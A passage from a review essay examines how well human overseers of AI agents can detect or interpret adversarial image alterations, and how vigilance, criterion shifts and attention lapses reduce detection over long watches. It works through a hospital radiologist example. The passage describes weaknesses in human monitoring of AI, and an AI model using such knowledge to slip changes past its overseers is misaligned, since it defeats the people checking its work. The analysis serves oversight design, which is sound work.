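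The paper describes 35% as chance because volunteers had three options: the first picture, the second, or "both images are the same". But the third option was always wrong. Volunteers who saw no difference would score 35% if they answered "the same" for 30 of every 100 pairs and guessed on the rest. They would also score 35% if they answered "the same" for 60 pairs and picked correctly in 35 of the other 40, even though they would then be right seven times in eight whenever they chose a picture. The published error rate combines wrong picks with "the same" answers, so readers cannot tell from it which happened.

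At the higher levels, the scores put a lower limit on people's ability to detect the changes. Replacing each "the same" answer with a coin toss would raise the expected score, so the forced-choice formula gives a d′ of at least 0.39 at ε = 8 and 1.68 at ε = 16. If the bird study's false-alarm rate was around 20%, changes to faces at ε = 16 were about as easy to detect as changes to birds at ε = 8.

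Surprisingly, people did worse with the original in front of them. The scoring may partly explain this, since a yes/no hit rate includes lucky guesses, while the face test counted every honest "I see no difference" as an error. The bird pictures were also only 224 pixels square, while the faces were high-resolution photographs, whose pixels may have been smaller on the screen, making the grain finer. The two teams computed their alterations for different purposes, which probably left different patterns. The bird participants had also seen examples of the grain before they started. Neither study separates the effects of these differences.

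The same scoring problem affects *IAP* (2025), in which 28 people with a background in machine learning looked for an altered patch in one of two pictures. They found 94.5% of the patches made by one method and 4.2% of those made by another. Guessing between left and right would have scored 50%, so the 4.2% mainly reflects how often people were willing to say that either picture was altered. It is good evidence that few people would report such a patch, but not that they were unable to tell the pictures apart.

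*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) uses a better design. Viewers see two images in turn and say whether they are identical. Each altered image and its clean version are used in four trials: altered then clean, clean then altered, both altered, and both clean. Someone who guesses or favours one answer averages 50%, and researchers can measure the false-alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

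### Alterations with no limit on pixel values

An attacker can change many pixels by a large amount, for example by recolouring a wall or redrawing a background, and the picture may still look natural. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) compared images from a generative model with conventionally perturbed images, using perturbations large enough to fool hardened classifiers about as often as the generated images did. In one comparison, people asked to pick the altered image from a pair were right 92.9% of the time for perturbed images but only 76.8% of the time for generated ones, both well above the 50% expected from guessing.

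*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more careful test of six newer attacks. Three change colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. The 346 participants had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw the images one at a time, drawn at random, so they usually had no original for comparison.

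The researchers required positive evidence that an attack was imperceptible: the average ratings of real and altered images had to lie within 0.2 points of each other. None of the attacks came close:

| Attack | Method | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Attempts that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14% |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 31% |
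| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 45% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 8% |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 43% |

These are average ratings, not hit rates. Across all six attacks, the averages for real and altered images differed by about 1.7 standard deviations. This difference is a crude equivalent of d′ and is similar to the illustrative figure for birds at ε = 8.

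People had the most trouble spotting AdvPP, an attack that rarely fooled the classifier, and most easily spotted the attack that fooled it most often. This is the reverse of the result for ordinary classifiers and tiny perturbations. Part of the reason may be that Fazlija and colleagues used a hardened classifier, which may have forced the attacks to make more conspicuous changes.

Subtle attacks also made people doubt genuine photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, participants rated real images lower and spent more than 8 seconds on each image, compared with 6 or 7 in the other experiments. An overseer who expects subtle tampering may likewise become slower and less sure of clean images.

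Software was a poor substitute for these viewers. Measures that compare whole collections of images ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order to people, and even the best single-image measure rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, recognised most alterations from four of the attacks but gave AdvPP images an average rating of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale.

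### How the tests differ from the job

All these participants knew that they were looking for alterations. The advertisement for SCOOTER asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could earn a place on a leaderboard. The researchers also excluded people who failed their checks. In the first of the six experiments, only 74 of the 128 people invited remained in the final sample. A hospital cannot exclude the scans that its radiologist approved while distracted in the way that these researchers excluded participants.

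Altered images were also common in these studies. They made up half of the images in SCOOTER and 40 of every 50 in the bird study, where someone who called everything altered would have been right 80% of the time. Every pair in the face study contained an altered image. Manipulations are presumably much rarer outside these studies, and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare. Participants in the bird study also saw each photograph in five versions, so they could sometimes compare an image with one they remembered.

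In all these respects, the experiments probably overestimate what a radiologist looking for a bleed would notice. Radiologists do have some advantages over people recruited online. They know what normal scans look like, and they can zoom in, adjust the contrast and look for longer than a few seconds. None of these experiments tested whether that expertise helps them notice tampering.

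## Whether people see what an altered image means to a machine

Detecting that someone altered an image is a different task from interpreting the alteration, which means working out the machine's answer from the picture. An overseer may notice a strange grain in a photograph of a vase, for example, but see nothing in the grain to suggest that the machine classifies the picture as a cat.

An alteration can also push a person's own judgement slightly toward the machine's mistake, whether they noticed nothing or saw the grain and dismissed it. This influence would harm an overseer's judgement, whereas being able to interpret the alteration would help.

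### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone ran eight online experiments on interpretation. In seven of them, participants were asked to match pictures with the answers a machine had given for them. In the other, participants named the pictures themselves. The researchers recruited 400 people for one experiment and 200 for each of the others.

Five of the experiments used "fooling images", patterns that a network confidently classifies as a familiar object although most of them look like nothing in particular. One is a round golden blob that the network labelled a bagel. Nobody made the blob by altering a photograph of something else, so it is quite different from the altered head scan. The other three experiments, which are closer to the head scan, used handwritten digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed, photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, and computer renderings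 of solid objects with an added texture, such as an orange that a network labelled a power drill.

The table gives the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance, and the share of images on which participants did so. The last column gives the average rate of matching, taken from a reanalysis by Dujmović and colleagues.

| Images | Options | Chance | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average match |
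|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 98% | 94% | 74.2% |
| 48 patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 71% | 61.6% |
| 48 patterns | 48 labels | 2.1% | 88% | 79% | 10.1% |
| 48 patterns, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 2.1% | 90% | 81% | 10.0% |
| 8 patterns like TV static | 8 images for a given label | 12.5% | 81% | 100% | 29.0% |
| 100 altered digits | The 9 other digits | 11.1% | 89% | 73% | 16.0% |
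| 22 photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 87% | 100% | 73.5% |
| 106 altered solid objects | Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 83% | 78% | 59.6% |

The second experiment was meant to rule out crude matching by colour. A golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so participants had to choose between "bagel" and the network's runner-up, "pretzel". They still tended to pick the network's top label, though less often. In the fourth row, where participants named the pictures themselves, the results barely changed.

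### How strong the agreement was

In most rows, more than 80% of participants beat chance, but the averages are much less impressive. In the two experiments with 48 labels to choose from, the typical participant matched the network on fewer than five of the 48 pictures, and Dujmović and colleagues point out that none of the 335 participants matched it on even half.

The two sets of figures differ because of how Zhou and Firestone counted. A person picking labels at random would match the network once in 48 pictures on average, so they counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, whether the person had two or 48. They also counted half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how blindfolded participants would score under this rule. About 37% would get one match by luck and another 26% would get two or more, so 45% would count as agreeing with the machine.

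The real participants scored 88% and 90%, clearly better than guessing. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the count is a reasonable way to show that some agreement exists, but it is a poor measure of how much there is.

A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, reanalyzed the first experiment with a stricter rule, counting people as above chance only if their score was too high to put down to luck. That takes about 32 matches in 48 two-way choices. Under this rule, the share of participants above chance fell from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of images fell from 94% to 85.4%. Most of the effect remains in that experiment, which was the easiest.

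Agreement also varied widely from picture to picture. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular answers for 63% of the pictures, but its average rank was ninth or tenth because hardly anyone chose it on some pictures. One pattern that the network labelled a chain-link fence does look like one. Agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures.

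The altered digits are probably the most relevant case for oversight, since each had both an obvious correct reading and the machine's incorrect classification. People picked the machine's digit 16% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

### Changing the labels and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and shape. For example, the network labelled one pattern, which contains a glowing orange curve, a volcano. A person can choose that label by elimination if the other three options are drawn at random. So the researchers offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could involve a glowing orange curve.

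They did the same for ten patterns. With random alternatives, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, about twice the chance rate of 25%. With alternatives that suited the picture, participants chose it 28.5% of the time.

That result is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers picked the rival labels by eye for their resemblance to the picture. But the network's 1,000 labels included the same rivals, and it still classified the picture as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. People could tell what sort of thing the pattern resembled, but not which label of that sort the network would give it.

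The choice of pattern mattered just as much. Each of the ten labels had five patterns, which the network classified with equal confidence. In a preliminary study, 100 people picked the pattern that looked most like the named object and the one that looked least like it. A new group who saw the closest matches agreed with the network's labels far more often than chance, while another group who saw the poorest matches agreed less often than chance. If people had general insight into how the network classifies penguins, swapping one "penguin" pattern for another should not have made such a difference.

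Participants did no better than chance on static-like images that a digit-reading network classified confidently. They were also at chance on new static-like images that Dujmović and colleagues made to fool two photograph classifiers, and they did not reliably beat chance on any individual image in that set.

The last of the new experiments bears on Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture that people should be able to make sense of alterations that transfer from one network to another. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns that ten networks classified confidently and in nearly the same way. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the other labels were random, but less often than chance when the other labels suited the picture. So people did not reliably agree with the networks, even on patterns that transferred between them. Zhou and Firestone could reply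 that the conjecture covers only systems that recognise things about as well as people do, and several of the ten networks were old or deliberately small.

In an earlier study, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) also asked 200 people how confident they were. Their confidence was far below the networks' 99.6%, even on the type of pattern where they agreed with the networks most. For that type, agreement on individual pictures ranged from 5% to 59%.

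People can use visible features to narrow down which label a machine might have given an image, and this is often enough when the list of labels is short and the labels are unrelated. The altered photographs, at 73.5%, are a good example, because the altered pixels sometimes look like a miniature version of the object named in the network's output. "Decipher" is too strong a word for what people do with most of the other pictures.

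In the experiment with static-like images, accuracy rose steadily over the eight trials, and Zhou and Firestone suggest that training could improve people's guesses. But some of the improvement may have come from elimination, because all eight images stayed on the screen throughout and participants could rule out any they had already matched confidently.

### Do hardened models err in more human ways?

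Most of these were ordinary networks, which make errors easily when an image is changed slightly. A network hardened against such changes relies less on fragile details, so people might find its mistakes easier to understand. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether hardened networks classify difficult pictures as people do.

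Researchers used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two hardened classifiers disagreed sharply. One might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose which of the two labels fitted and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They reported what they saw, without trying to imitate a machine. Ten people judged each picture.

Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to expose it. These results are close to 50% partly because of the experiment's design. The two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and people had to pick one of them, so exactly one classifier matched each choice and the average across all four had to be 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier usually agreed with people, but none did. Reznik and colleagues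 calculate that a classifier with humanlike judgement would have matched people's choices 85% to 88% of the time.

People usually agreed with each other. The majority view of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. But the classifiers matched people's choices only about half the time, even when people said they were certain.

Seventeen other hardened models, which played no part in making the pictures, give a fairer estimate of the general gap between models and people. Their answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's answers matched 81.3% of the time. The models that held up best against attacks were no closer to people than the rest. So even when an overseer finds a picture easy to read and all their colleagues agree, they can't safely assume that a hardened model gave the same answer.

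### Influence during a brief glimpse

In the experiments on influence, people say what they see, or which picture looks more like a given thing, rather than guess what a machine sees. Researchers then check whether an alteration aimed at a machine has shifted people's answers.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns. Participants chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The exposure was short so that people would make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, because a small effect is hard to measure in someone who is always right.

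If people make more mistakes on altered pictures, the alteration may just have made the pictures worse. So the researchers also turned each alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version has the same amount and kind of noise, but it no longer lines up with the animal's ears or outline. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright version fooled them between 57% and 89% of the time. People also made more mistakes with the upright version than with the flipped one.

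In another condition, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered toward "dog" and have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. Poor picture quality would not favour either answer, yet more than half the time people chose the one the alteration favoured.

Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped version. They acknowledge that the alterations were easy to see at ε = 32, and that an upright alteration may have covered up the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. In a version without a time limit, people still got 13.5% of the altered cats and dogs wrong, against 8.9% with the flipped alteration, which suggests that covering up accounts for some of the effect.

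### Influence with unlimited time

To get around these problems, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare two nearly identical versions of a picture instead of identifying what was in it. People could look at both versions for as long as they liked before answering a question such as "Which image is more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same vase, so people could not use the object itself to choose between them. The alterations ranged from ε = 2 to ε = 16.

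They ran this test in three forms, each of which deals with a doubt about another:

| Participants | First picture | Second picture | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, altered to be more of a cat to the machine | The same cat, altered to be less of one | One version might simply be sharper |
| 396 | Something else, altered toward "cat" | The same picture with that alteration mirrored left to right | One version might look more distorted |
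| 389 | Something else, altered toward "cat" | The same picture altered toward "truck" | The question sounds like nonsense |

In all three forms, people agreed with the machine more often than not. Averaged over the sizes of change, they chose the predicted picture about 54% of the time in the first form and 56% in the other two. This tendency grew with ε and was statistically reliable even at ε = 2.

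The most serious rival explanation was that people were choosing by how distorted the pictures looked. Mirroring an alteration keeps its size and texture, but may make it harder or easier to see against a particular picture. The researchers found that pictures altered toward "cat" looked more distorted than those with the mirrored alteration, but a further control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

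The third form gives a simpler reason to believe them. Participants saw the same pairs of pictures in different blocks of trials, and were asked about cats in some blocks and trucks in others. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would be right for one question and wrong for the other, scoring 50%. The participants' choices instead changed with the question.

The result did not come from a few odd pictures, and more noticeable alterations were no more effective. People made relatively few errors when classifying single altered pictures, even at ε = 16, so the alteration had not made the vase look like a cat.

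The reason for this lean is less clear. Veerabadran and colleagues think people and networks both respond to complicated statistical regularities in natural pictures. In a separate comparison, people preferred alterations made with a newer type of network. These alterations tended to follow the edges of objects, but edges correlated only weakly with people's choices (0.16). An independent network's response to a picture also correlated only weakly with people's responses (0.13 to 0.29).

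### How small the influence is

At ε = 2, people in the cat-or-truck version chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A neural network that had played no part in making the alterations did so on 85.3%. The forced-choice formula turns these into sensitivities:

People: √2 × z(0.52) = 1.414 × 0.050 ≈ 0.07

Network: √2 × z(0.853) = 1.414 × 1.049 ≈ 1.48

By this measure the network was about twenty times as sensitive. Inattention explains a little of the gap, because a participant who isn't looking scores 50%. But even if people had guessed on half of the trials, they would have scored 54% on the rest, which is a d′ of only 0.14.

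The effect is too small to see in one person's answers because it changes about two choices in every 100 pairs. Telling 52% from 50% with the usual statistical safeguards takes around 4,900 trials, so the experiments needed hundreds of people.

This d′ measures only whether the direction of the alteration, toward cat or toward truck, affected people's answers, not how well they detected alterations. Both pictures in the cat-or-truck test were altered, by up to the same amount, so a viewer could detect every alteration, have no reason to choose either picture, and score 50%. Another viewer could score 52% without detecting any. Redgrave and Czajka, by contrast, asked people directly whether a photograph had been altered. They measured a different ability, so their results are not comparable with the d′ of 0.07.

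It is also uncertain whether the influence is unconscious. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary. This resembles what Cheesman and Merikle described, where people believe they are guessing but still beat chance. However, the remark is informal, and participants might well not report a slight hunch that one picture is "somehow more cat". Confidence ratings on every trial would be better evidence.

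### When the influence is large

Some alterations do sway people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. Alterations computed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, but alterations computed with a hardened network changed about 90% of people's answers at the largest size in the main tests. When the researchers designed alterations to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

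The ordinary-network result is compatible with Veerabadran and colleagues' finding, because a preference of two percentage points between almost identical pictures would be very hard to spot when people are naming an obvious dog.

These changes were much bigger than ε = 2. Gaziv and colleagues capped the total change to a picture instead of the change to each pixel. Assuming that pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual with such caps, the largest cap allows a typical change of about 20 steps per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. Random noise of that total size does not change people's answers. The hardened network arranged the changes in ways that often added recognisable features of another animal. Results were much the same for viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds, but no test let people look for as long as a minute.

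It is debatable whether such a picture fools people. If enough of a dog has been changed into a bird, "bird" may be a fair description of the altered image. Whether people are fooled or are describing the image accurately makes little difference to an overseer who doesn't have the original.

### Evidence from the brain, and pictures only a machine can read

Brain scans might show whether alterations affect people in ways their answers don't reveal. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used existing scans of four people looking at 1,000 ordinary pictures, along with neural networks, to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Tiny alterations to the pictures, which a pilot test suggested were invisible to people, badly disrupted the predictions. Predictions based on networks hardened against such alterations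 changed less.

That study shows that popular models of the brain are fragile, but it didn't scan anyone looking at an altered picture. The authors say the effect of such alterations on real brain responses is unknown. They expect alterations made with hardened networks to have more meaningful effects, which fits what Gaziv and colleagues found in behaviour, but this still has to be tested.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) used brain imaging to study how people respond to images made to fool networks (*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images*). People recognised one type of altered image as belonging to its original category, and their brain responses to such images differed from the responses inside a network. This is some evidence that people and networks process alterations differently, though it doesn't rule out a lean as small as 52%.

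An alteration can also make an image unrecognisable to people while a machine still classifies it correctly. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied small photographs altered until they looked like coloured noise, which a network still identified with complete confidence and 100% accuracy. Five people who tried to name the objects were right 85% of the time on clean pictures, 63% at a medium level of change and 8% at the largest, where they mostly answered "cannot tell".

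That last figure is based on 12 judgements, one of which was right, and random noise of equal size had about the same effect on people. The general pattern is still believable. People can easily see that the picture has been altered, because it is obviously ruined, but they find it almost impossible to interpret. An overseer shown such a picture beside a confident and correct label has no way to check the label.

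### What the two tasks mean for an overseer

Unlike Zhou and Firestone's participants, an overseer has to become suspicious unprompted. If the overseer can't see how the agent interpreted the image, they must also guess that interpretation unaided, from everything the agent could have answered. In the closest test of this, people chose from 48 labels and matched the machine on one picture in ten.

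An overseer often doesn't have to guess how an agent read an image. If an agent reports a low probability of a bleed, the radiologist can check that reading against the scan. The ability to guess matters more when an agent reads many images to reach a decision and shows only the decision. If the agent also listed what it took each image to show, overseers could compare the list with the images, which they have some chance of doing correctly, instead of guessing, which people do badly.

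Small alterations probably pose little danger to a judgement that is already clear. A radiologist who can plainly see a bleed is unlikely to miss it because of a change at ε = 2. One who is torn between two readings is easier to sway. If the 52% carried over to such cases, the alteration would tip about two in every hundred undecided cases towards the attacker's choice. None of these studies tested this with doctors or scans, and the true figure may well be lower, since a scan offers other evidence to go on, unlike the pairs of vases. Veerabadran and colleagues worry more about populations, because an effect too weak to matter to one person could shift the overall result across millions, much as pooling many weak observers can reveal a faint signal.

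The findings of Gaziv and colleagues complicate the case for hardening. Hardening forces attackers to make larger changes, which may be easier to notice, but changes computed with a hardened model can also look like real content. If the same happened with medical images, a radiologist might see a convincing patch of healthy tissue where the bleed had been and approve the agent's report because it matched the image.

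## How long watches and rare signals affect detection

In the experiments on altered images, people worked for a short time and saw an altered picture every few trials. An overseer may watch for hours at a time and go weeks without a real manipulation. Long watches and rare signals both lower the share of signals that people report. Psychologists have studied these effects since the Second World War, mostly in radar operators, inspectors and students, so applying their results to someone watching an AI agent takes some guesswork.

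### Mackworth's clock

During World War II, British airborne radar observers made long flights over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review, reports that they missed more blips the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

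Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a clock. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white dial, one small step per second. Sometimes it skipped a step, and the observer had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's movements. Observers worked alone and weren't told how well they were doing, as Toth (1960) explains in *Auditory Vigilance as a Function of Introversion-Extroversion*.

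Over a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detections over a watch the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in hundreds of experiments, and most of it comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, combined 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss for stationary signals was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger when observers had to follow something that moved or changed, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes.

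Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Toth reports that performance held up when observers alternated half-hour watches, when they learned how they were doing, and when they took 10 milligrams of amphetamine an hour beforehand. Telling them in advance to watch very carefully made no difference.

Shalev describes a group who had to watch the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the caller urged them, an hour in, to try harder. Another group was told to expect more skips after an hour, when an aircraft on a second display would enter a "danger zone", but this briefing had no effect.

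The experiment can't show whether the encouragement helped or only the ringing phone did. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the call as an interruption that works much like a break. Either way, a memo asking radiologists to watch for tampering resembles the briefings that failed.

The averages also hide large differences between people. *Human Factors Research on Vigilance Performance* (1961), a US Army research plan, cites an experiment in which 20% to 50% of a group showed no decline. In another, people who detected many visual signals in one session tended to do so again up to four weeks later (correlations of 0.82 to 0.91). But someone who is good at one monitoring task is not necessarily good at another, so a clock test would be a doubtful way to choose overseers.

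### Stricter or less sensitive?

A fall in hits can mean that observers have become worse at telling signals from noise (a lower d′) or more reluctant to report signals (a higher c). False alarms help separate these explanations, because growing reluctance should reduce false alarms along with hits. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent argued in 1961 that observers were becoming more reluctant in watch-keeping studies, where hits and false alarms sometimes fell together.

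Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published an experiment in 1963 in which observers' criterion became stricter during the watch while their sensitivity (d′) held steady. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not fall in that experiment, so there was no decline in detection to explain. A second experiment in 1965 was more convincing. Observers saw a flash every 3.5 seconds and had to spot the slightly brighter ones. Each time, they answered "yes" or "no" and added "sure" or "not sure". Their sensitivity again did not fall.

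Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reached the opposite conclusion, also in 1963. Their observers watched a continuously moving clock hand for brief pauses, and d′ fell with time on watch. It fell even in forced-choice versions of the task, where reluctance to report a pause can't be mistaken for failure to see one.

One explanation is the event rate, the number of things an observer must judge per minute, whether or not they are signals. In 1965 Jane Mackworth asked observers to spot brighter flashes among ordinary ones and found that their sensitivity (d′) fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman turned this into a general rule that sensitivity falls only if events come fast, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard.

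Parasuraman tested the rule by playing listeners 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listeners heard a series of identical tones and had to spot one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Others heard bursts of noise and had to spot a tone inside one of them, which didn't require remembering earlier sounds. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, as they would if listeners had adopted a stricter criterion. But d′ fell only for listeners comparing loudness at the faster pace.

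By this rule, a radiologist who approves a few cases an hour should lose little sensitivity. Someone who watches an agent's actions scroll past in real time might lose more, particularly if they have to remember what the agent normally does to spot an odd action.

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that measured sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many where the rule predicted no loss. The median effect size was a moderate 0.55. They concluded that a real loss of sensitivity was far more common than researchers had thought.

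A measured fall in d′ can be false when observers raise almost no false alarms, as often happens in these tasks. Suppose an overseer catches 89% of altered items in the first hour and 77% in the last, with no false alarms on 50 clean items in either hour. The usual correction for zero false alarms sets the estimated false-alarm rate at 1% for both hours, so d′ appears to fall from about 3.6 to 3.1. But the hit rates would be the same if d′ had stayed at 3.5 and c had risen from 0.5 to 1.0. In that case, the overseer would be expected to raise 0.6 false alarms on the first 50 clean items and 0.15 on the last 50, a difference that a test of that size would rarely show.

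Thomson, Besner and Smilek demonstrated this problem in 2016. Participants watched a stream of words and responded when one named a four-legged animal. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects, which hardly anyone mistakes for an animal. For another group, a few named animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the analysis included all the words, but when it included only the animal words, the criterion became stricter and sensitivity did not fall.

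They concluded that modern experiments provide little evidence of sensitivity loss. Critics replied that they had ignored much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree that rejecting sensitivity loss in every situation goes too far. Even so, many of the losses that See's group counted may come from stricter criteria that the studies failed to detect.

### Lapses of attention

Observers also sometimes stop attending altogether because they are daydreaming, looking away or briefly nodding off. A lapsed observer's answer has nothing to do with what is on the screen. Signal detection theory in its basic form has no place for this, but adding it takes only one more step:

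hit rate = λg + (1 − λ)Φ(d′/2 − c)

Here λ (lambda) is the lapse rate, and g is the probability that a lapsed observer guesses "yes". Φ (phi), the inverse of z, converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. The first part of the formula covers lapses and the second covers the rest of the time. The false-alarm rate uses the same formula with −d′/2 in place of d′/2.

The table uses invented values to show what could happen over a long watch if d′ stayed at 2 and g at 0.1.

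| | Early in the watch | Late in the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate (λ) | 2% | 15% |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hit rate | 68% | 51% |
| False-alarm rate | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| d′ calculated while ignoring lapses | 1.96 | 1.71 |

The overseer goes from missing about a third of altered items to missing about half, even though they see just as well when paying attention. The stricter criterion alone would have reduced the hit rate to 57%, and the extra lapses alone to 60%. Anyone who used the standard formula for d′ would wrongly conclude that the overseer had become less sensitive.

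Lapses could also explain some of what Jane Mackworth and Taylor found. Even in a forced-choice test, an observer who isn't paying attention gets half the answers wrong. With the lapse rates in the table, the measured d′ would fall from about 1.9 to 1.5 even if the observer's true d′ stayed at 2.

An overseer with a strict criterion misses mostly faint signals, but one whose attention lapses misses obvious ones too. At a lapse rate of 15%, the overseer in the table would report a glaring manipulation only 86.5% of the time. Making manipulations more visible, for instance by hardening the model that attackers must fool, cannot raise detection above that limit.

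Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't identify lapses, because they provide two numbers and the model has four unknowns (d′, c, λ and g). In 2021, McCarley and Yamani addressed this problem by varying signal strength and fitting psychometric functions for the beginning and end of a watch. Changes in the curves suggested lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more frequent lapses by the end.

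Larger datasets have supported the changes in criterion and lapses but not the loss of sensitivity. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2022), Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez applied the method to existing data from 553 people, who had to notice when an arrow sat slightly out of line, and they report no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to remember a standard, and that this memory may have become less precise while their eyesight stayed the same.

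*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a test of 356 people under conditions that should have made a loss of sensitivity likely. Participants judged 40 times a minute whether two small marks in shifting visual noise were unusually far apart. Over time they became more cautious, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often during lapses, but there was decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The paper also reanalyses an earlier experiment and attributes its apparent loss of sensitivity to the wrong statistical model.

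Growing reluctance and lapses are therefore the best-supported causes of the decrement. Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks, most plausibly where people rely on a remembered standard. For example, a radiologist relies on one when judging whether a scan's grain looks normal without a reference scan open beside it.

Researchers also disagree about why attention lapses. Some think monitoring is so dull that people stop thinking about it, while others think it demands more effort than people can sustain. Grier (2003) compared a normal vigilance task with one designed to make people mindless, in which they pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back for the rare signal. Detection declined in both tasks, and both produced equally high workload and stress, which Grier took as evidence for the effort explanation. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* instead supports mindlessness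 and changing expectations, because using up a mental resource should have reduced sensitivity. Both explanations could be partly right, since people may find it hard work to keep their minds on something boring.

### Monitoring numbers instead of pictures

Overseers spend much of their time reading logs, figures and reports, which doesn't depend on faint visual signals. Gyles and colleagues built a monitoring task of this type, in which participants imagined they were watching a computer network for malicious activity. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers, one per server, and pressed a key if the set as a whole looked malicious.

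The numbers averaged 490 in normal activity and 510 in malicious activity, with a standard deviation of 20 in both cases. Someone who used only one number could therefore reach a d′ of at most 1. Averaging four numbers halves the noise, which raises the best possible d′ to 2. The watch lasted 12 minutes, and a fifth of the sets were malicious.

Between the first and last four minutes, the hit rate fell by only 1 percentage point. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.6, so the data are compatible with no decline at all. The model of lapses and guesses did find changes underneath:

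| | First 4 minutes | Last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse rate | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of guessing "yes" during a lapse | 70% | 56% |
| Typical error in judging the average | 8.7 | 8.0 |

Participants lapsed more but became slightly better at averaging. Adding their error to the unavoidable noise in the numbers implies that d′ rose from about 1.51 to 1.56 while they were paying attention. The lapses and guesses alone would have lowered the hit rate by about 1.4 points, and the better averaging would have raised it by 1 point.

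Their criterion hardly moved, unlike in most visual tasks. Gyles and colleagues suggest that this was because the instructions gave participants a boundary of 500, which is much easier to remember than exactly how grainy a normal scan looks. If so, overseers who check figures against a written limit should keep a steadier standard than those who judge whether something "looks off". People who look for suspicious reasoning in an agent's report may not get the same benefit, because such reasoning rarely comes with a number attached.

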